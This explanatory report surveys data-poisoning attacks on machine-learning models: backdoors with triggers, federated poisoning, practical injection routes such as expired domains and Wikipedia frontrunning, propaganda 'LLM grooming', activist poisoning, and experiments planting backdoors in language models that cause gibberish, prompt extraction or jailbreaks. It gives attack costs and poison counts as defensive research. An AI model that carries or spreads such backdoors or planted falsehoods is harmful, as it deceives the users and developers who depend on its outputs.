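A *subpopulation attack* makes a model fail on one kind of input, such as reviews of a certain product or photographs of people in a certain age group, rather than on inputs in general or on a single chosen input. The attacker picks the group by some visible characteristic, or uses a clustering program to find examples with similar features, and adds falsely labelled examples from that group to the training set.

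Suppose a model learns to tell good reviews from bad using 100,000 examples, of which 500 concern fishing equipment. An attacker who adds 500 mislabeled fishing reviews gives the model as many wrong examples as right ones for that group, though the poison makes up only about 0.5% of the training set. Even if the model then gets every fishing review wrong, its accuracy on a typical mix of reviews falls by at most half a percentage point, which the developer could mistake for ordinary variation.

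The attack works only to the extent that the model can treat fishing reviews separately. If it judges every review by the same few words, such as "excellent" or "broken", the other 99,500 reviews will dilute the poison. Larger models are usually better at learning rules for small groups, which also helps the attacker. Developers can look for the problem by measuring accuracy for each group, but only for groups they have thought to check.

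### Backdoors

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied what could happen when a company pays someone else to train its model. In their first experiment, a dishonest trainer copied a random selection of pictures of handwritten digits and added one bright pixel to the bottom right corner of each copy. The trainer then labelled the copies falsely and trained the network on them along with the original pictures.

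Gu and colleagues tested all 90 ways of making the model misread one digit as another. The error rate on clean pictures rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell slightly. When the bright pixel was present, the attack failed on at most 0.09% of pictures. The attack still worked when poison made up only 10% of the training set, although that is a large share by later standards.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a traffic-sign detector on a collection of 8,612 images, to which they added copies of stop signs that had a yellow square about the size of a sticky note and were labeled "speed limit". On clean images the detector was 89.3% accurate, compared with 90.0% for one trained without the added images, but it classified over 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then put a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign near their office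 and photographed it. The detector classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Accuracy on clean data stays normal for the same reason it did with the spam filter's trigger word in the previous section. The corner pixel was dark in all the original digits, so the network could learn to detect a bright pixel there without changing how it responded to anything else.

Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters in their digit classifier responded specifically to the trigger. Their traffic-sign detector had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in a later layer were active only when the trigger was present.

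The BadNets attacker has more power than someone who can only plant data. Gu and colleagues let the dishonest trainer change anything about the training process, and in some of the digit experiments they had to adjust the step size or batch size to make the attack work. These experiments show that a network can hold a backdoor without losing accuracy, but they are weaker evidence that an outsider could insert one by planting data alone.

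*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a much weaker attacker, who knew neither the model nor the existing training data and could only add examples. The target was a face-recognition system with about 600,000 training images. The attacker added a pattern to some pictures of faces, labelled them all as one person, and added them to the training set. Around 50 such pictures, less than 0.01% of the training set, were enough for a success rate above 90%. Five were enough for a backdoor triggered by variations of one particular picture rather than by a pattern on any face.

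The trigger could also be a physical object. In one demonstration, the system identified different people as the chosen person when they wore a certain pair of reading glasses, but not when they wore a different pair. The attacker had to supply false labels, which Chen and colleagues thought an insider on a data-collection team could do.

Researchers soon developed backdoor attacks that don't need false labels. In a *clean-label backdoor*, the attacker slightly distorts pictures of the chosen class to make them harder for the network to recognise, then adds the trigger. The labels are correct, but the network learns to rely on the trigger because it is now the easiest clue to the class. In a *hidden-trigger backdoor*, the poison images don't contain the trigger. The attacker uses feature collision to give them the same features as pictures that do, and shows the trigger only when the model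 is in use.

Later work extended backdoors to other kinds of data. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists text triggers that can be single words, whole sentences or a style of writing. Models that process both pictures and text can also have backdoors that activate only when one trigger appears in the picture and another in the text. Attacks on large language models have since become the main focus of backdoor research, and a later section covers how much poisoned data they need.

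### Poisoning in federated learning

In *federated learning*, participants such as phones or hospitals keep their data and train a shared model together. A central server sends everyone the current model. Each participant trains it briefly on local data and returns an *update*, meaning the resulting change to the parameters. In the simplest version, the server averages the n updates it receives:

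new parameters = old parameters + (update 1 + … + update n) / n

The participants then receive the new model and the process repeats.

A malicious participant can poison its local data, as in the attacks above, and then train honestly. In a system with 100 participants, its update counts for a hundredth of the average. But a participant can also send an update that training didn't produce. Suppose the attacker wants to raise a parameter from 2 to 3, and the honest updates for it average about zero. An update of +1 raises the parameter to only about 2.01, but multiplying that update by 100 raises it to about 3 in a single round. The same calculation works for all the parameters at once, so the attacker can prepare a model with a backdoor and replace the shared one with it.

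Many systems also give more weight to participants with more data, and the server often cannot check how much they have. The usual precaution is to limit the size of any update, which forces the attacker to make smaller changes over many rounds. Updates from honest participants may undo some of these changes.

An attacker who participates in federated learning can write the model update directly, which NIST classifies as model poisoning, not data poisoning. Someone who plants a document on the web can affect the model only through the gradient the developer calculates from it. The federated attacker also receives the current model in each round and can adjust the attack, whereas someone who plants documents usually has to do so before training begins. The server can't check the training data for poison because it never receives the data, although it may be able to exclude a participant whose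 updates look suspicious.

Poisoned local data can harm a model even without inflated updates. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Shen and colleagues on a related system where users submitted disguised features of their data. Poisoning 10% of the training data caused the model to misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. Gu and colleagues point out that the developer would probably notice such a failure in testing.

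### Do the attacks work on an unfamiliar model?

Researchers usually test an attack on a model and training routine they chose themselves. If the attack depends on those choices, its success rate may be a poor measure of the danger to anyone else. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced four well-known clean-label attacks in roughly their original settings, then changed one thing at a time to test for this dependence.

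Ordinary changes made several of the attacks much less successful. When the developer used data augmentation, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51%, and that of the surrounding method fell from 88% to 19%. When the victim's network differed from the one the attacker had used to make the poison, feature collision, the surrounding method and the hidden-trigger backdoor all had success rates below 20%. Flipping the target picture horizontally reduced the success rate of feature collision to 7%, so an attack that works on one photograph of a car might fail on a photograph of the same car from another angle.

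Some of the poisoned examples were also easier to notice than the attacks' inventors had claimed. One supposedly clean-label picture of a cat was no longer recognisable as a cat. Several studies had used only a few pairs of classes, which greatly affected the results.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested six attacks under the same conditions on CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of the training images and limiting each pixel change to 8 brightness levels out of 255. The middle columns below show results when a developer retrains only the last layer of a pretrained network.

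| Attack | Roughly original setting | Last layer, known network | Last layer, unknown network | Whole network from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Surrounding the target | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye, a later variant of surrounding | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
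| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26% |

The last column is somewhat unfair to attacks designed for pretrained networks. The column for unknown networks is a better test of them, and none reached 10% there. Gradient matching did much better than the others against networks trained from scratch. Its 26% success rate is an average over three types of network, only one of which the attacker had used to make the poison. An attack that works about one time in four may still be worth trying if the attacker loses nothing when it fails.

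Geiping and colleagues partly addressed the problem of unfamiliar networks by computing the poison on six networks of three types at once. Its success rate on VGG11, an older type of network, rose from 8% to 35%, and the average over all three types was 41%. But two of the six networks were VGG11s. The result helps an attacker who can guess a short list of likely networks, but it doesn't show whether the poison works on a network missing from that list.

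They also tried Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on a customer's data without revealing its design. With 0.1% of ImageNet poisoned, the wrong label was the model's first choice in one run out of five and among its top five choices in all five. They tested only one target, and the changes to the pictures were up to four times as large as in their main ImageNet result.

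Since then, most progress has come from assuming that the attacker knows more about the victim's training, as the metagradient method and the one-poison proof do, or from other kinds of attack.

The criticism therefore still applies to clean-label attacks on images, which rely on details of how a particular network represents a picture. It applies much less to attacks that openly teach a false association. Both backdoors that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested were clean-label. Chen and colleagues used false labels and needed no knowledge of the network, and a dictionary email will affect any filter that learns by counting words. Such attacks mainly require the attacker to get the examples and their labels into the training set.

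Schwarzschild and colleagues also questioned whether the poison rate is a good measure of an attacker's effort. When they kept it at 1% and changed the size of the training set, the attacks' success rates followed no consistent trend. The poison rates below come from experiments of very different sizes, so they are only a rough guide to effort.

| Class of attack | Access the attacker needs | What the developer would see | Poison rate in experiments |
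|---|---|---|---|
| General damage | Adding, altering or relabelling examples | Lower accuracy overall | About 1–3% |
| Unlearnable examples | Control of one's own data before publication | Little benefit from training, or a worse model | 20–100% |
| Clean-label targeted attack | Publishing altered examples, and usually knowing the type of network | Normal accuracy, with an error on the chosen input | About 0.05–1% |
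| Subpopulation attack | Adding or relabelling examples from one group | Lower accuracy for that group | Depends on the size of the group |
| Backdoor with false labels | Adding examples with chosen labels | Normal accuracy unless the trigger is present | From under 0.01% to 10% |
| Clean-label backdoor | Publishing altered examples, and usually knowing the type of network | Normal accuracy unless the trigger is present | About 1–2% |
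| Federated poisoning | Taking part in the training | Anything from no visible change to general failure | One participant may be enough |

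## How does poison get into a training corpus, and has it happened?

The experiments described so far mostly assume that the attacker's examples are already in the training set. An outsider could get them there by, for example, buying web addresses that a dataset still points to, editing Wikipedia shortly before someone copies it, or posting comments on other people's pages. Researchers have estimated how well each of these methods would work, but they planted no poison on the live web to do so. Real cases are harder to interpret. People have manipulated spam filters and chatbots, but in the best-known recent cases the false material seems to have reached users through live web search, and there is little evidence that it changed what a model had learned.

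### Buying expired web addresses

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described a weakness in large image datasets. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, many of these datasets contain only a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and developers download the images themselves. LAION-400M lists about 400 million images this way, and COYO-700M lists about 750 million.

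The image at an address can change after the publisher makes the list. Domain names are rented, and if the owner stops paying, someone else can buy the name and put different images at the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning*, because the publisher and the developer see different content. The attacker doesn't need to know when a developer will download the dataset, because every later download will include the new images.

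In 2023, an attacker could have spent $60 on expired domains and controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 40,000 images for LAION-400M. Carlini and colleagues estimate that $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets, although their list of individual datasets gives slightly lower minimums, from 0.01% to 0.61%. Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

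The attack works only if people still download the images. To check, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests they received. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. In six months they counted over 800 downloads they could have poisoned, but their servers returned a "not found" message each time.

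An attacker who buys a domain can replace the images but not the captions, which are in the published list. Carlini and colleagues got around this by choosing images whose captions already contained the words they needed. In their own copy of LAION-400M they replaced 1,000 such images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of trials. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter classify a chosen picture as indecent, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. Unlike in a clean-label attack, the poisoned images didn't have to look innocent, because nobody looks through hundreds of millions of images.

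Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this. They searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. In CC3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, they found only one such domain among those hosting more than ten images. A domain-name speculator had bought it and was answering every request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison, which detects any change to an image file, found two more candidates, but both domains still belonged to their original owners.

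By August 2022, 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed, nearly half the dataset. The researchers examined a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. This is evidence against large-scale abuse, but only for two datasets and one method of attack. An attacker who replaced a few hundred images on a domain outside the sample would have gone unnoticed. Publishers can prevent the attack by releasing a digital fingerprint of each image, and six of the ten datasets now have them.

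### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

A false edit to Wikipedia can reach a training set even though editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl its live pages, but it offers them complete copies, or snapshots, which it was making on the 1st and 20th of each month when Carlini and colleagues studied it. An edit that is in an article when Wikipedia copies it remains in that snapshot, even if an editor removes it from the live page a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call making an edit just before a snapshot *frontrunning*.

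The timing is fairly predictable. Copying the English Wikipedia takes nearly a day. Several programs do it in parallel, each working through its share of the articles in numerical order at a steady speed, and Wikipedia publishes the time at which they start. The attacker can therefore estimate

copying time ≈ new start time + (previous copying time − previous start time)

If the program that makes Wikipedia snapshots reached an article five hours after it started last time, it will probably take about five hours this time. Wikipedia doesn't publish when each article was copied, but an attacker can work it out from which edits made it into the previous snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could usually predict the copying time to within an hour. They also found that, over 18 months of edit histories, about 32% of reverted edits had stayed up for more than an hour.

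An attacker has to edit an article shortly before the snapshot captures it, because an earlier edit may be reverted first. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits optimally could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Their median, 8.2%, was higher than the English figure largely because smaller Wikipedias have more predictable snapshots.

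Nobody could poison that many articles in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, so they did not test these obstacles. But they assumed only one attempt per article, and an attacker targeting a few particular articles could keep trying. Wikipedia could make the attack much harder by copying articles in random order, or by waiting a day for corrections before releasing a snapshot.

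The danger also depends on how much of the training data comes from Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. An attacker who poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles would poison about 0.004% of the documents in such a corpus. Most of the other documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and an attacker can't know in advance which of those pages a developer will use.

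### Posting comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues considered an attacker who posts automated comments on very many web pages, hoping that some of the comments end up in a training set. They estimated the *inclusion probability*, the chance that content planted on a page reaches the final corpus, by multiplying its chances of getting through each stage on the way.

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 edition of Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of these pages, they replaced real comments with poison in the form of short questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. They then processed the pages with the tools that Dolma 3's developers had used.

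| Stage | Share of pages that pass | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when a program extracts the page's text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked sites | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the test for English | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the test for quality | 47.1% | 0.13% |

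The last three stages together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. The inclusion probability is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

In an experiment covered in the next section, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section and the attacker can skip them, which leaves only about 6,400 that would need a comment. An attacker could reduce that number by choosing pages in English, since the language test removes about 60% of the pages that reach it.

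Several things make the attack harder. Graf and colleagues found that only about 23% of pages with comment sections let people post without an account. If the attacker used only those, the figure of 190,000 pages would rise to more than 800,000. Many sites also have spam filters or moderators, which don't show up in a saved page. The comment must be online when the crawler visits. A 37-word comment is a small part of most pages, so 250 pages with such comments may not have the same effect as 250 documents written as poison.

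Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's whole share of Dolma 3, but the 0.13% figure is for an attacker who has commented on every page that has a comment section.

The filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mainly on the page around it. Pages with poisoned comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time and pages with their original comments 7.2% of the time, a difference that Graf and colleagues didn't consider significant. They also asked a language model to rewrite the poison over several rounds, telling it each time which versions had passed. This didn't noticeably improve the pass rate, presumably because the result still depended mainly on the rest of the page.

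To avoid harming real websites, Graf and colleagues only simulated the attack, posting comments on copies of WordPress, the most common platform for comments, that they ran on their own computers. The 3.4% therefore counts pages where commenting appears possible, not pages where an automated comment would stay up. The filtering results also come from a single open pipeline, whereas the large AI companies use their own crawlers and filters and publish little about them.

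Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements doesn't work as a way to poison a training corpus, even though anyone can pay to put text on thousands of other people's pages. Of over a million advertising slots in saved pages, 93% were empty, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl doesn't do. None of the slots contained a text advertisement. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the slots filled up, but usually with a separate embedded page whose text doesn't become part of the page around it. About 6% of the slots contained ordinary text, none of it from an advertiser.

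Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase several hundred poisoned pages, one paragraph at a time. Claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3% of the pages. Gibberish survived in 1.2%, and poison that depended on repeating a passage word for word survived in 1.0%. Harmful answers to dangerous questions survived in 70% of cases, but the trigger meant to produce them survived in 6.7%.

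Rewriting therefore protects well against backdoors with an artificial trigger but much less against ordinary propaganda, because a good paraphrase preserves a false claim in fluent English just as it would any other claim. This also limits what we can infer about comments from the figure of 250, since the backdoor in that experiment produced gibberish, the kind of poison that rewriting removes best.

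### Contractors, uploaded datasets and user feedback

Attackers with some access to the developer's data can poison it directly instead of relying on a crawler. Companies pay contractors to label examples and write model answers for post-training, and a dishonest contractor can choose both the content and the label. Because post-training sets are small, one person can contribute a noticeable share.

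Developers also reuse datasets and models that strangers have uploaded to public sites such as Hugging Face. *Data poisoning*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, says researchers found malware in Hugging Face's top trending model repository in May 2026. Malware attacks the computer of the person who downloads it, so this was not data poisoning, but it shows that a hostile upload can become popular before anyone notices.

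Many services also learn from their users, for example from ratings of a chatbot's answers or from the "report spam" button in an email program. An attacker with enough accounts can supply false feedback. This has happened to spam filters. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers regularly reported large amounts of their own spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Unlike the attacker in the SpamBayes experiments, these spammers could label their own messages as legitimate. Google's account is good evidence that the attempts took place, but it doesn't include how much spam got through as a result.

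The most frequently mentioned case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. The company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Many of the worst messages came from a function that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to say, which required no learning. Tay also wrote some offensive replies of its own, and Microsoft had advertised it as a bot that learned from conversation, so poisoning may have played a part. But Microsoft's apology didn't explain how Tay learned, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of its behaviour came from new training data.

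### The Pravda network

Florian Tramèr, one of Carlini's co-authors, told IEEE Spectrum that the incentive to poison text models would be greatest once companies used them in search engines. Companies have since done so, which also lets attackers influence answers without affecting training. A false page can mislead a chatbot with web search within hours, but the effect ends when the chatbot stops retrieving the page, as with prompt injection.

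The Pravda network is a group of automated news sites that spread pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 3.6 million articles on 150 sites in 2024, according to PSM7's *Росія отруює чатботи пропагандою*. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, found the sites so awkward for human readers that it suspected they were meant for machines. In early 2025 it introduced the term *LLM grooming* for mass-producing false stories to influence what language models output.

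That suspicion is plausible but rests mainly on how the sites look. The evidence of intent is more direct for another Russian operation. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans of the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under Western sanctions. The plans included reference websites, to be built specifically for AI companies to scrape into their datasets, and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. They are evidence of the agency's aims, but they don't show whether it achieved them.

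NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of cases, and some cited the network's sites. This figure doesn't separate the effect of training data from that of web search, though news reports often present it as proof that Russia has poisoned the training data. An answer that links to a Pravda article shows that the chatbot found the article in a search. To show an effect on training, researchers would have to repeat the test with web search switched off, preferably comparing versions of a model trained before and after the claim appeared.

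When a model repeats a claim that the network published, it might not be possible to blame the network, because the model may have learned the claim from the original source or from one of many other copies. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports on an investigation by the German broadcaster NDR, which found that 80% of the sources for the network's German edition were channels on the messaging service Telegram, including those of Russian state media.

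Studies of how this material reaches AI assistants' answers suggest that it comes through search. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants around the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages. The share didn't rise before the election. These figures cover many outlets besides the Pravda network.

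The think tank Demos reached similar conclusions about a different Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), Demos analysed about 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six supported the outlet's false claims, another 31% used them without naming the source, and 52% contradicted them. In one case, a model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials and cited the outlet as its source. Demos calls the technique "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from retrieved documents.

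It is unclear how often ordinary users see such answers. The chatbots NDR tested cited the Pravda network in only 2 of 30 queries. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the European Union receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. It multiplies several rough figures, treating the share of people who use chatbots for news as a number of monthly visits and using Google searches to estimate how many of those visits concern Ukraine. The true number could be several times higher or lower, and the estimate doesn't distinguish answers influenced by web search from those influenced by training data.

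At least some of the Pravda network's millions of articles have very likely ended up in a training corpus, since Graf and colleagues found that fluent false claims survive processing well. But developers may block the sites by name, and a few thousand articles might make no difference on a subject that reliable sources cover well. There is good evidence that Russian propaganda reaches chatbots through search, but the network's effect on their training has not been proven.

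People easily confuse the two routes. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, for example, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him as the world's best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the title, training isn't a realistic explanation, because developers don't collect data, train a large model and release it in a day.

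### Nightshade and the activists

Some people poison data openly and consider it justified. The best-known tool is Nightshade, which Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago introduced in 2023. It applies feature collision, described in the previous section, to a whole concept rather than a single target picture. If artists post enough drawings of dogs that have the features of cats, an image generator trained on them starts to draw cats when asked for a dog.

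Shan and colleagues reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a single concept in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. This works because even a huge dataset contains relatively few pictures of any one thing, so there are few clean examples to dilute the poison. The researchers tested models they had trained themselves, so the result isn't evidence that artists have damaged a commercial generator.

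Others want to damage AI models in general. Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect corrupted training data. Futurism, citing The Register, reported that the people behind it work for major American AI companies. They say they are doing it because machine intelligence is a threat to humanity. There is no public evidence that the corrupted data has reached a model, and developers who know about the project can try to filter out the data.

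In a third campaign, members of r/poisonai, a Reddit forum with about 46,000 followers, post invented news in the hope that AI systems will repeat it. In June 2026, they got the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into the AI summary in the DuckDuckGo search engine, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). DuckDuckGo appears to have corrected the summary since.

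AdNews writes that the language model "absorbed" the story, but this was almost certainly another case of web search. Krytyka Polityczna's *To głupsze, niż myślisz. Tak manipuluje się twoim chatbotem* notes that DuckDuckGo uses other companies' language models rather than building its own. It also describes research at Cornell University in which as few as 13 planted words could make an AI search agent repeat a false claim, particularly if they closely resembled the user's question. In that study, the answers to about half of the queries included posts by ordinary users on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia.

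The activists' defenders mostly argue that AI companies took people's work without asking. An article from The Conversation, republished by Stuff (2026), presents data poisoning as civil disobedience and compares it to workers sabotaging production to win better conditions. Thomson, who researches visual communication, describes it as a response to companies that violate the moral rights of artists and users.

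The main objection is that the poison might do more damage to systems the activists never meant to attack than to their intended targets. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that large AI companies check and filter their data, while systems for hospitals or banks may rely on smaller datasets with fewer checks. Adding false information to the web also makes it worse for everyone else who uses it. Segre's *Envenenar la IA* raises the question of whether artists could be legally liable if a model they had altered harmed a third party.

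Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, doubts that any of this amounts to resistance. He agrees that the limits of AI systems are easy to expose, citing Google's AI summaries, which described an invented cat with a top hat as speaking Cantonese. But he finds it hard to see how such tricks oppose the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-made content.

These objections are stronger against false news than against Nightshade. An altered drawing still looks like a drawing to people who visit the artist's website, and it harms only a model whose developer trains on it. The false story about Trump misled people who were looking for information, and there is no sign that it made any model worse. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that AI companies will probably tolerate some poison because they need so much human writing. He also said the activists do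 much the same as companies that write posts to get chatbots to recommend their brands. Reddit has taken no action against the forum, which it considers satire.

### Has anyone poisoned a frontier model?

None of these cases is a confirmed example of an outsider changing the behaviour of a leading commercial model by poisoning its training data. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on any web-scale dataset. Vectra AI checked surveys and analyst reports and found no figures for how often data poisoning happens.

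Lakera, another security company, reports a smaller incident in which hidden instructions in code on GitHub poisoned a DeepSeek model during fine-tuning, when someone trained the model further on the contaminated code. Lakera says researchers documented this in January 2025, but the account has no independent confirmation. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show that an attacker had poisoned the model DeepSeek released to the public.

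A convincing case of poisoning would need evidence that the poison was in the training data and changed the model's behavior. Outsiders can rarely provide either, since most leading developers keep their training data secret. The developers could investigate, but they have little reason to publish what they find. A backdoor is also invisible until someone uses its trigger, and a planted claim looks like any other chatbot mistake. The lack of a confirmed case is reasonable evidence that poisoning hasn't caused obvious, widespread damage to these models, but much weaker evidence that nobody has tried it or that no backdoor is already in place.

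## How much poison does a large language model need, and does it last?

A few hundred poisoned documents can give a language model a simple backdoor. In an experiment published in 2025, 250 poisoned documents made models of four sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Backdoors that would be more useful to an attacker have needed far more poison. Post-training removes some kinds of planted behaviour but not others, and researchers disagree about whether larger models retain such behaviour better or worse than smaller ones.

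### Measuring poison as a share of the data

Earlier research on poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) set that share at 0.1% of all tokens, or a billion tokens in a trillion-token corpus. They considered this realistic because the Wikipedia attack described in the previous section could have poisoned about 0.27% of the corpus they drew on, although newer corpora rely much less on Wikipedia.

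Zhang and colleagues trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with the poison at random positions. They then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots, first by fine-tuning them on sample answers and then by *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The poison consisted of invented conversations between a user and an assistant, written in the formats of five existing chatbots. The researchers left out the format of their own finished models because an outsider wouldn't know it.

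They tried three backdoors. The first made the model write gibberish, and the second made it repeat the text it had been given, which can include an operator's confidential instructions. The third, a *jailbreak*, was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests that its safety training had taught it to refuse. They also tried an attack without a trigger, which was meant to make the model recommend one product over another, or state a false fact, to every user who asked.

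After post-training, the gibberish backdoor still worked on up to 100% of prompts. In models with more than a billion parameters, the prompt-stealing backdoor extracted more of the hidden text than a hand-written request did from a clean model. The planted preferences and false facts also persisted, but the jailbreak did not. An automatic classifier rated the poisoned models no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to learn such a complicated behaviour.

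The gibberish backdoor worked about as well at a poison rate of 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly survived post-training at 0.001%.

All these models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant one million tokens of poison. The experiment therefore couldn't show how much poison a larger corpus would require. For a corpus 100 times as large, an attacker would need 100 million tokens if the share of poison matters, but still only one million if the absolute amount does.

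### Measuring poison by the number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested which of these is right in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poison documents in each model's training data.

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model out of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. This gave eight combinations of model size and corpus size, with corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination three times with each number of poison documents.

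They used the gibberish backdoor because it is easy to measure before post-training. Each poison document began like an ordinary text and turned into random tokens after the trigger. To measure success, the researchers used perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

where p₁ is the probability a language model assigns to the first token, given what comes before it, and so on. If every token has a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. Sensible text has a low perplexity, and random tokens have a very high one. Souly and colleagues compared what each model wrote after 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text became noticeably worse.

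The attack failed with 100 poison documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and the trigger then raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the corpus for the 600-million-parameter model but 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, after they had processed similar numbers of poison documents.

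There are two plausible explanations. Clean text may not dilute the backdoor because it doesn't contain the trigger, as in the spam filter that gave a trigger word its own weight. Or clean text may dilute it, but larger models learn more from each example, and the two effects happen to cancel out. Among models of the same size, quadrupling the clean text made little difference, which suggests that there was little dilution to cancel out. The result applies only to backdoors, and the general damage that Halder and colleagues studied does grow with the poison rate.

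Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with a model needing a fixed amount of poison. Their gibberish backdoor clearly worked with one million tokens of poison, and they reported no clear success with 100,000. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, which is between those two amounts.

### A different backdoor, and what further training does to it

To check that this wasn't limited to gibberish, Souly and colleagues tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They started with a published copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved halfway through its training, and resumed training with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. The backdoor had similar success rates in models trained on the same number of poison examples, whatever the poison rate.

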